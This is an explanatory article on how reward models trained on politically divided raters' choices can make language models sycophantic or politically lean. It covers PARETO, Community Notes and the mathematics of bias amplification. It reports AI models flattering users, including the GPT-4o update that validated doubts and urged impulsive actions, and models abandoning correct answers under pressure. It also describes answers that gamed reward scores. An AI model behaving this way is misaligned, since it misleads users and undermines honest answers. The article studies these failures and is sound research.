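# Aggregating feedback from politically divided raters when training reward models

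## How do human ratings become a reward, and why does political division matter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers adopted it because qualities such as tact or safety are hard to capture in a single correct answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The people who make these comparisons, called raters, therefore have considerable influence over the finished model's behaviour. Raters disagree on political questions, often along party lines, so their choices can reflect their politics as well as their view of which answer is better.

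### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard training sequence. A language model first learns language and general knowledge from a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers that people have written, so that it follows instructions, before raters become involved.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a large study of AI answers on twenty issues, including whether a city should move part of its police budget to social services. Its prompts were adapted from real Reddit posts. Suppose the model writes two answers to the police budget question. Answer A supports the move on the grounds that social workers handle many mental-health calls better than armed officers do. Answer B opposes it on the grounds that slower police response would hurt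 poor districts most. A rater reads both and picks A. This adds one record to the preference data, containing the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

From many such records developers train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They often build it from an existing language model by removing the final layer, which produces words, and attaching one that produces a score. Raters never supplied scores, only choices, so the developers need a rule that links the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

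P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The log-odds that a rater prefers A to B equal A's score minus B's. Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, so the higher-scored answer wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 raises that to 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because only the gap matters.

Training uses the formula in reverse to find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 73 out of 100 raters picked A, the best-fitting score gap is about 1. Because the reward model works from features of the text, it can also score answers no rater has seen.

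### Training the language model against the score

The reward model now stands in for the raters. The language model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Developers usually add a penalty that holds the language model near its starting point, and the quantity they maximise is

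average score − τ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and τ sets how much it counts. In the best solution, each answer's probability is its starting probability times exp(score/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If A and B start out equally likely, A scores 1 point higher and τ is 0.5, the trained model writes A about seven times as often as B. Training can thus turn a modest tilt in the scores into a larger one in the answers.

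The designers' intentions affect this calculation only through the score. If raters favoured accurate answers, accuracy raises the score and the model becomes more accurate. If they also favoured answers that were long, confident or in line with their politics, the same adjustment makes those traits more common too. Liu and colleagues describe models that drifted into wordy or exaggerated answers that scored well but that people judged poor.

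*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding such behaviour in check. OpenAI made the changes together, so nobody can say how much of the shift came from the buttons. OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company began to withdraw it within days.

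Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs of answers, a method called direct preference optimisation. This method uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, so raters' leanings enter the training in the same way.

Human raters are also no longer the only source of the score. A capable language model can choose between answers instead, sometimes by applying a written list of principles. Liu and colleagues note that many systems keep some human supervision because an AI judge can have its own biases. OpenAI combines signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit its Model Spec, a written statement of how its models should behave. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, but not whether a city should move its police budget. The score on such questions depends on somebody's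 judgement, whether a rater's or that of the people who wrote the principles.

### Leaning, flattering and being wrong

The GPT-4o update is a case of sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines as a model's tendency to agree with a user's view when the facts or sound judgement call for correction. The user may only imply the view, for example by asking why so-called experts lie about climate change.

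In politics, people easily confuse sycophancy with political lean, where a model's answers favour the same side whoever is asking, and with plain error. For example, three models might each answer the police-budget question for two users, one who supports moving the money and one who opposes it.

| Model | Answer to the supporter | Answer to the opponent | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans to one side | Recommends the move | Recommends the move | All correct |
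| Agrees with the user | Recommends the move | Recommends against it | All correct |
| Is wrong | Gives both cases fairly, but misdates the last budget vote | Gives both cases fairly, but misdates the last budget vote | One false |

If its users split evenly between the parties, the agreeing model favours neither party on average, so a test that only averaged over users would rate it neutral. It is still sycophantic, even though it states nothing false, because each user hears only their own side's arguments on a contested policy, and sound judgement requires hearing the other side's too. The misdated vote helps neither party and does not depend on who is asking. Shapira and colleagues distinguish such failures of competence from sycophancy because they occur even when the user has expressed no view.

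An answer can have more than one of these faults. A model that confirms a false crime figure to a user who already believes it is both wrong and sycophantic. If it does this only for users of one party, it also leans politically.

Sycophancy, error and political lean need different tests. To detect sycophancy, researchers typically keep the question fixed, add a user's opinion to it, and see whether the answer changes. To detect error, they have to check the answer against the record. To measure lean, Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on contested issues and their approval of AI answers, without telling them which model wrote each answer. On average, the default answers of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models won more approval from the liberal side than from the conservative side, and Grok's did not. The pattern varied by issue, and on a few issues most of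 the models' defaults fell on the conservative side. Lean in this sense is a difference in approval, which does not show that an answer is false. The study deliberately chose questions of value, such as whether to favour carbon taxes, over questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing.

### How partisans judge evidence

A reward could pick up a political lean or sycophancy from raters who judge evidence and arguments by whether they favour their own political side. Psychologists commonly test for this habit, called partisan motivated reasoning, by showing people material that is identical except for the side it helps.

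In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment rated the methods of invented studies on whether the death penalty deters murder. Both groups thought the research was better when its results supported their view, even though the methods were the same. In another experiment, Democrats and Republicans read the same welfare policy and liked it more when told that their own party backed it.

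Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, pooled 51 such experiments, with over 18,000 participants in the United States. The average correlation between whether the material suited a person's politics and how favourably that person judged it was 0.245. It was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, which is no real difference. On this evidence, choosing raters from either party alone would not avoid the problem.

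It is less clear why people do this. Partisans follow different news, so two people may judge a claim differently because they know different things, even if neither wants to protect their side. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that rational and motivated learning often look alike. In their first experiment, they varied real endorsements of ballot propositions and whether people saw the endorsements before or after other information. The order should not matter to someone who is only weighing evidence, and they found no sign of motivated processing. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* (2023) also leaves the cause open, but notes that people are more likely to believe headlines that suit their politics.

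The best evidence here for motive comes from an experiment by Tyler Hubeny and two colleagues, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* The researchers gave more than 600 Americans a sham personality test and randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged claims such as "Spain has produced more Nobel laureates than Greece". Random assignment removed systematic differences in what the teams knew, but people still accepted claims more readily when the claims favoured their own team.

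The dispute matters less for a reward model than for psychology, because preference data record what a rater chose but not why. A choice that comes from one-sided news looks the same as one that comes from loyalty. The cause matters more to anyone who hopes to fix the problem by recruiting better-informed raters. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, asked Germans to judge factual claims about climate and migration as true or false. The correct response suited the left for some claims and the right for others, and the researchers measured bias as the difference in a person's accuracy between the two sets. By this measure, someone with firm left-wing views who does equally well on both sets is not biased. Bias was distinct from education and political knowledge, so well-informed raters may still be biased.

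All of these experiments used research findings, policies or factual claims. The results make it plausible that partisans would judge AI answers the same way, but none of the experiments tested this.

### One score from a divided panel

The largest working system for combining ratings from politically divided people is outside AI training. It is Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking programme of the social network X, in which users write short notes that correct or add context to posts and other users rate them. It began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021 and was renamed in November 2022, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026). At first a note appeared when a large enough share of raters approved of it, but raters tended to favour notes from their own side. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani,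 Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that on 28 February 2022 X switched to a bridging algorithm, which looks for approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed the public data up to June 2026. After removing notes and raters with very few ratings, they had 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million people. The news outlet Indicator reports that Meta and TikTok have copied the idea.

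The standard reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which Liu and colleagues point out treats all raters, in its usual form, as sharing one set of preferences. In the earlier example, 73 of 100 raters chose answer A, which favoured moving the police budget. Perhaps all of them cared only about the quality of the argument, found A slightly better, and differed by chance. Or perhaps 73 supported the policy, 27 opposed it, and each picked the answer on their own side. The formula gives a gap of about 1 in both cases. In the second case, the gap depends on how many supporters of the policy happened to be on the panel, and a panel from a more conservative city could have reversed the sign. The language model still has to train on one score for each answer, even when the raters disagree about what the answer should be.

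## Do partisans prefer AI answers that agree with them?

Partisans do prefer AI answers that agree with them. When an answer argues for one side of a political issue, people on that side approve of it far more than their opponents do. The preference is much weaker when the alternative is an answer that presents both sides. The largest body of evidence is PARETO, a dataset that Stray and colleagues built from participants' ratings.

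### One-sided and balanced answers

For each of their twenty issues, the researchers took ten Reddit posts, ranging from neutral questions to strongly worded ones for or against the policy. They collected eight AI answers to each post, or 1,600 in all. Five were default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. For the other three, they asked GPT to write one answer for the policy, one against it, and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree.

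For each of four issues, participants stated their own position on the policy, read one randomly chosen answer, and then rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers scored the replies from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", in steps of 0.25. An average of 0.75 therefore means that the typical participant agreed with the statement, not that 75% of participants approved.

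| Type of answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Readers rated answers favoring the other side about 0.27 lower than answers favoring their own, a difference of slightly more than one step on the five-point scale. Each side rated balanced answers only 0.06 lower than answers favoring its own side. Few readers strongly disliked the balanced answers, which received ratings of 0.25 or lower 4% of the time, averaged over all seven statements, compared with 14% for one-sided answers.

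The table also shows that liberals liked GPT's default answers slightly better than its balanced ones, while conservatives liked the balanced ones considerably better. The make-up of a panel could therefore determine what a model learns. Even if every rater was careful and sincere, a mostly liberal panel would tend to reward the default answers and a mostly conservative panel the balanced ones.

"Liberal" and "conservative" here describe a person's position on the issue in question, not their party. Many participants held liberal positions on some issues and conservative ones on others. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little connection with the main liberal–conservative divide.

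On some issues, balance lowered approval much more than it did on average. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for a balanced answer than for one on their own side. On moving police money to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Because every balanced answer followed the same format, Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people disapproving of the other side being included at all. Some comments fit that explanation, such as one participant's remark about school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". But GPT wrote all the balanced answers, and if it argued one side weakly on an issue, that side's approval would also have dropped.

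The participants' task differed somewhat from that of raters who supply preference data. They scored answers one at a time instead of choosing between two, so the results do not show how often an own-side answer would win a direct comparison. They were also reading replies to a stranger's post. The study measured self-agreement, a rater's tendency to prefer answers that match the rater's own views. Raters might separately favour answers that side with whoever wrote the prompt (deference to the asker), but the published averages do not test for that.

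### Which answers look biased

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, and another with a chatbot instructed to question their views and raise other perspectives. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a fourth talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, repeated this with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

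People preferred chatbots that affirmed their views to ones that challenged them, and chose to interact with the affirming ones. For example, an affirming chatbot argued for gun control with a supporter and against it with an opponent. People considered the affirming chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both kinds to favor one side.

Asking raters to pick the less biased answer, instead of the better one, may not keep partisanship out of their choices. In the earlier police-budget example, answer A supports moving the money and answer B opposes it. If raters notice bias mainly in answers that challenge them, supporters of the move will mark A as less biased and opponents will mark B, the same choices they would have made when asked for the better answer. A reward model trained on these choices would still favour whichever side had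 more raters on the panel, and the developer would also have data that appear to show that side's answers are unbiased.

Results from PARETO suggest that asking raters about fairness instead of approval might help a little. On average, agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" was at most 2% lower for a balanced answer than for one on the participant's own side, so raters who judge fairness would penalise balance less than raters who judge approval. But this also means that participants found a one-sided answer in their favour about as fair as a balanced one, and a question about bias should distinguish the two.

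People have similar trouble detecting slanted wording. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which liberals and conservatives were both worse at telling biased statements from unbiased ones when the statements matched their politics. Liberals tended to perceive more bias in statements they agreed with than moderates did, so leniency towards their own side doesn't fully explain the result.

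### Personal advice and everyday tasks

People also prefer agreement on matters far from politics. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour.

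Participants trusted the affirming models more, rated their replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and were about 13% more willing to return to them for similar advice. Many described these models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Similarly, Rathje and colleagues' participants saw affirming political chatbots as unbiased.

Affirming replies usually sound friendlier, so people might prefer them for their tone. Cheng and colleagues tested this by writing affirming and non-affirming replies in two styles, one warm and human-like and the other neutral and machine-like. Affirmation had a significant effect on rated quality, but style did not. Of their findings, this one probably carries over best to politics, since it suggests that disagreeing politely would not close the gap in ratings.

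Other parts carry over less well. The participants were judging advice about their own conduct, real or imagined, so they had reasons to protect their self-image that may not apply to a paid rater reading an answer about carbon taxes. The experiments also compared only affirmation with disapproval, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. That corresponds to PARETO's comparison between own-side and opposing answers, but it doesn't show how people would have rated advice that laid out both parties' points of view.

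Naveed and Fain (2026) studied a more political setting in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They made four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by varying its instructions. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, two sycophantic versions were told to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and a baseline version had no such instructions. Two hundred people then used one of the versions to discuss three policy proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

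On five-point scales, the objective version scored lowest for both satisfaction (an average of 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the baseline) and trust (3.73, compared with 4.26). Participants also found it the least respectful. But in a separate test, in which a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept wrong answers to factual questions, its final answers were correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version.

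The instructions that made the model more accurate under pressure also made it less popular in conversation. The participants never saw those factual questions, though, so the study does not show that people knowingly prefer falsehoods. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately from agreement, and they say that either could have lowered the ratings. Cheng and colleagues' result is some evidence that agreement was the reason, but it comes from a different kind of conversation.

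The sycophantic versions scored no better than the baseline. The baseline already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time in standard tests, so more agreement may have had little room to raise its scores. If so, raters' preference for agreement would push a blunt model towards agreeableness more strongly than it would push an agreeable model towards flattery. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails, and there was no detectable difference in the quality of their final drafts.

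### Partisan ratings of fact-checks

All of these participants were in experiments. Birdwatch, the pilot that later became Community Notes, shows what politically engaged volunteers did on a working platform. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand analysed its data in *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (2022). They found that the partisanship of the people involved predicted ratings far better than the content of the posts and notes did. MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022) gives the figures:

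| Who rated the note | Rated helpful, written by a Democrat | Rated helpful, written by a Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| Republicans | 25.9% | 87.1% |

Democrats rated Republicans' notes lower than Democrats' notes, but Republicans rated them 61 percentage points higher. A difference in quality can't explain that reversal on its own, because worse notes should get lower ratings from both parties. Some of the gap may come from volunteers choosing which notes to rate, since a Democrat who seeks out the most irritating Republican notes will give more low ratings than one who reads notes at random.

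The gaps look much wider than PARETO's, but the two are hard to compare because one set of figures counts yes-or-no verdicts and the other averages ratings on a five-point scale. The participants also differed. Birdwatch users were enthusiasts who had volunteered to check posts, while Stray and colleagues recruited paid participants and randomly assigned what they read. Companies that train models on paid raters' comparisons probably have raters more like Stray's participants, while a company that learns from whichever users choose to click a feedback button may have raters more like Birdwatch's.

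### Is this motivated reasoning?

Partisan motivated reasoning would produce ratings like these, but so would careless reading or differences in prior beliefs, trusted sources or values, even among raters with no wish to protect their side.

Raters who reason in the same way, and don't want any particular result, can still rate the same answer differently because they started with different beliefs. Suppose an AI answer asserts that moving police money to social services reduced violent crime in some city. Two raters who know nothing about the model think it is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). Before reading the answer, the first rater thinks the claim is 80% likely to be true and the second thinks it is 20% likely. By Bayes' rule, the first should then think there is a 60% chance that the model is reliable, and the second a 34% chance,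 so the first will rate the answer higher.

The main objection to the classic experiments is that prior beliefs, rather than political loyalty, may explain why participants leaned toward their own side. In the 1979 study of capital punishment, participants who believed that the death penalty deters murder had some reason to suspect the methods of a study that found otherwise. The same objection applies to the 51 experiments pooled by Ditto and colleagues, wherever the two sides began with different beliefs about the facts. Little and Nunnari's ballot experiment, which found no sign of motivated processing, is consistent with this objection. However, the experiment with Team Spain and Team Greece shows that loyalty can produce a lean without prior beliefs, though it doesn't show how much of the lean in real politics comes from loyalty.

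Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, with 1,183 people, bears on this dispute, though they designed it for another purpose. They separated validation from one-sided facts by having some chatbots supply facts and others only agree or disagree. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, explains that whether a chatbot affirmed or challenged people affected how extreme their views became only when it supplied facts. Enjoyment depended mainly on validation. People who update sensibly on a biased selection of evidence would change their views in this way. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) offers a Bayesian account: someone who takes an agreeable chatbot's replies as fresh evidence becomes more confident, even without a motive to. The enjoyment is harder to explain this way. A thumbs-up probably reflects enjoyment at least as much as a considered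 change of mind, so motive may matter more in feedback data than in studies of belief.

People may trust sources from their own side more, and early evidence suggested that Republicans on X tend to pick Grok over the more neutral Perplexity for fact-checks. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, tested whether a chatbot's politics made its corrections less effective and found that it mostly did not. They built one fact-checking chatbot that drew on left-leaning outlets and another that drew on right-leaning ones. Across two experiments with 705 people, both chatbots reduced trust in false headlines and raised it in true ones, even among users on the opposite side. The chatbot's perceived politics mattered only for true headlines that were politically distant from the user. For those,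 a chatbot that users saw as politically distant raised trust less.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment that led Democrats and Republicans to believe that ChatGPT was biased against their party. ChatGPT then persuaded them less, so distrust of the source affects how people respond to an AI answer. Such distrust does not easily explain the gap in PARETO, because participants did not know which model wrote the answers, although they could still have guessed an answer's politics from its arguments.

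*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) varied a chatbot's party and opinion separately. The study randomly assigned 1,983 Americans to a chatbot that spoke as a member of their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had picked. Participants found it less satisfying to talk to a co-partisan who disagreed or an opponent who agreed. They seem to have responded to both party and opinion, since a preference for agreement alone would not explain lower satisfaction with an agreeing opponent than with an agreeing co-partisan, and party loyalty alone would not explain why a co-partisan's disagreement mattered. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, however.

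PARETO's questions concern values, and a person who thinks abortion is wrong has not made a mistake in reasoning by giving a low score to an answer defending it. The entire gap of 0.27 could reflect honest disagreement about policy. Sincere judgments could also explain the odd result on fairness, since someone who believes one side has no case may think it unfair to give that side half the space. PARETO is therefore only weak evidence about why partisans prefer answers that agree with them, though it is strong evidence that they do.

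Raters who click at random make every answer look average, which narrows the gap between the sides. Raters who skim are more of a problem because they may judge an answer by whether they agree with its first sentence. Stray and colleagues ran quality checks and required a written comment of at least 60 characters on each answer, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of their result. Commercial raters who work quickly through long lists of comparisons may be more careless.

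### Telling the explanations apart

An experiment can separate these causes only if it changes one and holds the others constant. The designs below would do this with AI answers.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Ask about invented cities, or give all raters the same evidence first | The partisan gap shrinks |
| Trust in the source | Put different party or company labels on identical text | Ratings follow the label |
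| Values | Plant the same factual error in answers for each side | Both sides catch it equally often, but still prefer their own side's answer |
| Inattention | Pay for careful work and set a minimum reading time | The gap shrinks, and raters catch more errors on both sides |
| Motive | Assign people to teams at random, with no difference in knowledge | Raters still favour their own team's answers |

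The planted error is probably the most useful test for training purposes because, unlike a comparison of two opinions, it gives the researcher a fact to check the rater against. If conservatives overlook a false crime figure in a conservative answer but catch it in a liberal one, their values can't explain the difference, because the figure is equally false in both. Their beliefs still could if the figure sounds plausible only to conservatives, so the error has to be one that neither side has heard before, such as a misquoted number from a document the rater has just read. None of the experiments on AI answers described above included such a test.

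Developers need to know why partisans prefer different answers, because each cause has a different remedy. Better pay and slower work would help with inattention. Raters who disagree because they believe different things could check claims before choosing. The results from He and colleagues give some reason to expect that these raters would accept corrections even from a source on the other side. But participants also shifted their trust when the chatbot's fact-check was wrong, so fact-checking could mislead raters too. Hiding a model's name deals with distrust of particular companies, but a large gap remained in PARETO even though participants did not know the name.

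Training will not make raters with different values agree on abortion, and a developer has no grounds for calling either group's ratings defective, so the developer has to decide how to combine legitimate preferences. When ratings differ because of partisan motives, telling raters to be fair is unlikely to do much if they already believe they are being fair. The developer has to correct for their lean afterwards, for example by comparing ratings from both sides.

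A correction of this kind can also remove good information. In the Birdwatch data, Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's post as a Democrat's, and Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a Democrat's post as a Republican's. Partisanship affected whom people chose to check. But MIT Sloan reports that when professional fact-checkers examined 57 of the posts that users had flagged as misleading, at least one professional agreed with the users in 86% of cases. The sample is small, but a rule that discarded flags simply because they came from the other party would have thrown out many correct ones.

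## How does a rater's bias turn into a model that flatters?

Raters who favour agreement can turn a language model into a flatterer if their bias carries through two stages of training. Developers first fit a reward model to the raters' choices, then train the language model to earn a high reward. Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when a bias carries over into the reward model and when the second stage makes it larger.

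Shapira and colleagues consider prompts in which a user states or implies something false. For example, a user might write that violent crime in their city doubled last year, when it fell, and ask what to do about the police budget. An agreeing answer goes along with the claim, and a correcting answer points out that crime fell. They define a model's sycophancy as the average probability that it gives an agreeing answer to such prompts.

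### From raters' choices to a gap in the reward

When a rater compares two agreeing answers, the choice might show which one is clearer or more polite. It doesn't show whether agreeing earns more approval than correcting, and neither does a choice between two corrections. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure bias only on mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. For each mixed pair, they take the probability that a rater picks the agreeing answer and convert it to log-odds. Their bias statistic is the average:

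bias = average of log(P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins))

This average gives more weight to answers that the base model, the language model before this training, is more likely to write. Raters tend to favour agreement if the bias is positive and correction if it is negative.

If the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly, the Bradley–Terry formula makes the score gap in every mixed pair equal to the log-odds for that pair. Agreeing answers then outscore correcting ones by the bias statistic, on average across the mixed pairs. The reward therefore favours agreement on average when the bias is positive and correction when it is negative.

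A reward model can score corrections higher on average even when raters choose agreeing answers more often. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning is about −0.09, because the few lopsided losses outweigh the many narrow wins. The reward model therefore scores corrections slightly higher on average.

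The result also depends on the reward model being able to fit the raters' choices. Bradley–Terry scores imply that if raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 by two to one, and answer 2 to answer 3 by two to one, they prefer answer 1 to answer 3 by four to one. Real raters may not follow this rule, and a pool of two parties can break it even if each party follows it. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four answers in which the bias was 0.32 in favour of agreement, but the best-fitting scores were on average 0.07 lower for agreeing answers.

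They also proved that a bias survives an imperfect fit if the reward model's errors are small enough, and that stronger biases can survive larger errors. For instance, if all the true and predicted win rates for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.20 is certain to survive as long as the reward model's predictions are off by less than 1.8 percentage points on average. With larger errors it may still survive, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

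### Why training enlarges the gap

The reward model's preference for agreement may be slight, but the language model then trains against it. How closely it follows the scores depends on the strength of optimisation, which Shapira and colleagues call β. This is 1/τ, where τ is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If every agreeing answer scores higher than every correcting answer by the same gap, the result is simple:

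odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × exp(β × gap)

With a gap of 0.20 and a strength of 5, training multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The resulting change in probability depends on the model's starting odds.

| Chance of agreeing before training | Chance after training | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 10% | 23% | 13 points |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 points |

In the general formula, the change in the model's chance of agreeing with the user is proportional to that chance times its chance of correcting the user. The product is 0.25 for a base model that is evenly split and about 0.01 for one that agrees 1% of the time, so training hardly changes a model that is almost certain to correct the user. Training can only shift probability between answers that the model already has some chance of writing.

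However, the chance that matters is that of the model agreeing after it has seen the user's opinion, and a model that knows the facts may still give way. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, saved at different stages of training, on multiple-choice questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer alongside the question, the models that had been through instruction or preference training adopted it on 12 to 52% of the questions they otherwise got right, but rarely on those where they had been surest. When the user made the same suggestion after the model had answered, these models switched on 61 to 100% of questions, and most gave up the answers they were surest of about as readily as those they were least sure of. A model could therefore be nearly certain about the crime figures when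 asked neutrally and still be easy to persuade in an argument.

The average gap is also reliable only when optimisation is weak, because strong optimisation gives great weight to the few answers with the highest scores. Suppose that all agreeing answers score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% are excellent and score 3. Agreement then scores 0.85 higher on average. If the base model agrees half the time, training at a strength of 1 raises agreement to 58%, but training at a strength of 2 lowers it to 26%, because the excellent corrections receive most of the weight. Similarly, if a few flattering answers score extremely well, strong optimisation can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average.

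Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the language model. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger N works like stronger optimisation. With 32 candidates, an answer whose score is at the 90th percentile is about 4% as likely to win as one at the top. If answers that agree with the user are unusually common among the top scorers, best-of-N selects them more often as N grows.

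### An illustrative panel

Suppose the false claim about crime is popular with party A, and the panel is split evenly between parties A and B. Members of A pick the answer that agrees with the claim 80% of the time. All the numbers here are invented for illustration.

If members of B pick the agreeing answer 20% of the time, the pool picks it 50% of the time. The log-odds are zero, so both answers get the same reward and training doesn't change how often the model agrees. But if members of B pick it 30% of the time, the pool picks it 55% of the time, and the log-odds are 0.20. If every agreeing answer gets a reward advantage of 0.20, a base model that agreed half the time will agree about 73% of the time after training at a strength of 5.

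The same thing happens with a mirror-image prompt, where the false claim is popular with party B. Members of B pick the agreeing answer 80% of the time and members of A pick it 30% of the time, so the tilt is again 0.20. The trained model will agree with each party's false claims in about 73% of its answers. It therefore flatters both parties equally, even though the panel was balanced.

Two biases produce these numbers. One is self-agreement, where members of each party pick the answer that fits their own beliefs. In a balanced panel, it cancels out if it is equally strong on both sides. The other is deference to the asker, which accounts for the extra ten points. Some raters who don't believe the claim still choose the answer that supports the person who made it, perhaps because it seems kinder or spares the user embarrassment. Deference doesn't cancel out, because members of both parties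 lean towards whoever wrote the prompt.

A developer who looked only at the first prompt could not tell deference from a difference between the parties. The table shows how often each group picks the answer that agrees with the user in three cases.

| Raters' bias | Prompt with A's false claim | Prompt with B's false claim | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal self-agreement | A 80%, B 20%, pool 50% | A 20%, B 80%, pool 50% | No change |
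| Equal self-agreement, plus deference | A 80%, B 30%, pool 55% | A 30%, B 80%, pool 55% | Agrees more with both |
| Weaker self-agreement in party B | A 80%, B 30%, pool 55% | A 20%, B 70%, pool 45% | Agrees more with A's claim, less with B's |

In the bottom row, no raters defer to the asker, but Party B's raters are less partisan or more careless than Party A's. They would produce the same figures if they were as partisan as A's raters but clicked at random a third of the time. The model ends up with a political lean, even though the data from the first prompt are the same as in the row above. Prompts from both sides are needed to tell the two cases apart. The PARETO data from Stray and colleagues include such prompts, so they might allow a similar comparison on questions of value.

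Raters who care about accuracy counteract this bias. If both groups in the middle row picked the false answer ten points less often, the pool would pick it 45% of the time on each prompt. The same training would then cut agreement from 50% to about 27%. A modest change in raters' behaviour can therefore determine whether the model usually confirms a false belief or corrects it.

Balancing the panel can cancel self-agreement but not deference. Even a bridging score might leave deference in place, since raters from both parties share it.

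### When the person asking is also the rater

In the example, members of both parties rate the answers to every prompt. Some systems instead ask the person who wrote the prompt to rate the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward learned from these ratings favors sycophancy more than one learned from independent people's ratings.

They argue that when users rate answers to their own prompts, the raters' preference for answers they agree with always favours the user's view. Each party's members would rate the answers to their own party's false claim. Even with no deference, they would pick the agreeing answer 80% of the time on both prompts. That is a tilt of 1.39, and training at a strength of 5 would raise agreement from 50% to 99.9%. If the same people served as independent raters on a balanced panel, their beliefs would produce no tilt. Having equal numbers of users from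 each party wouldn't help, because each prompt would still go to a rater who shares its author's belief.

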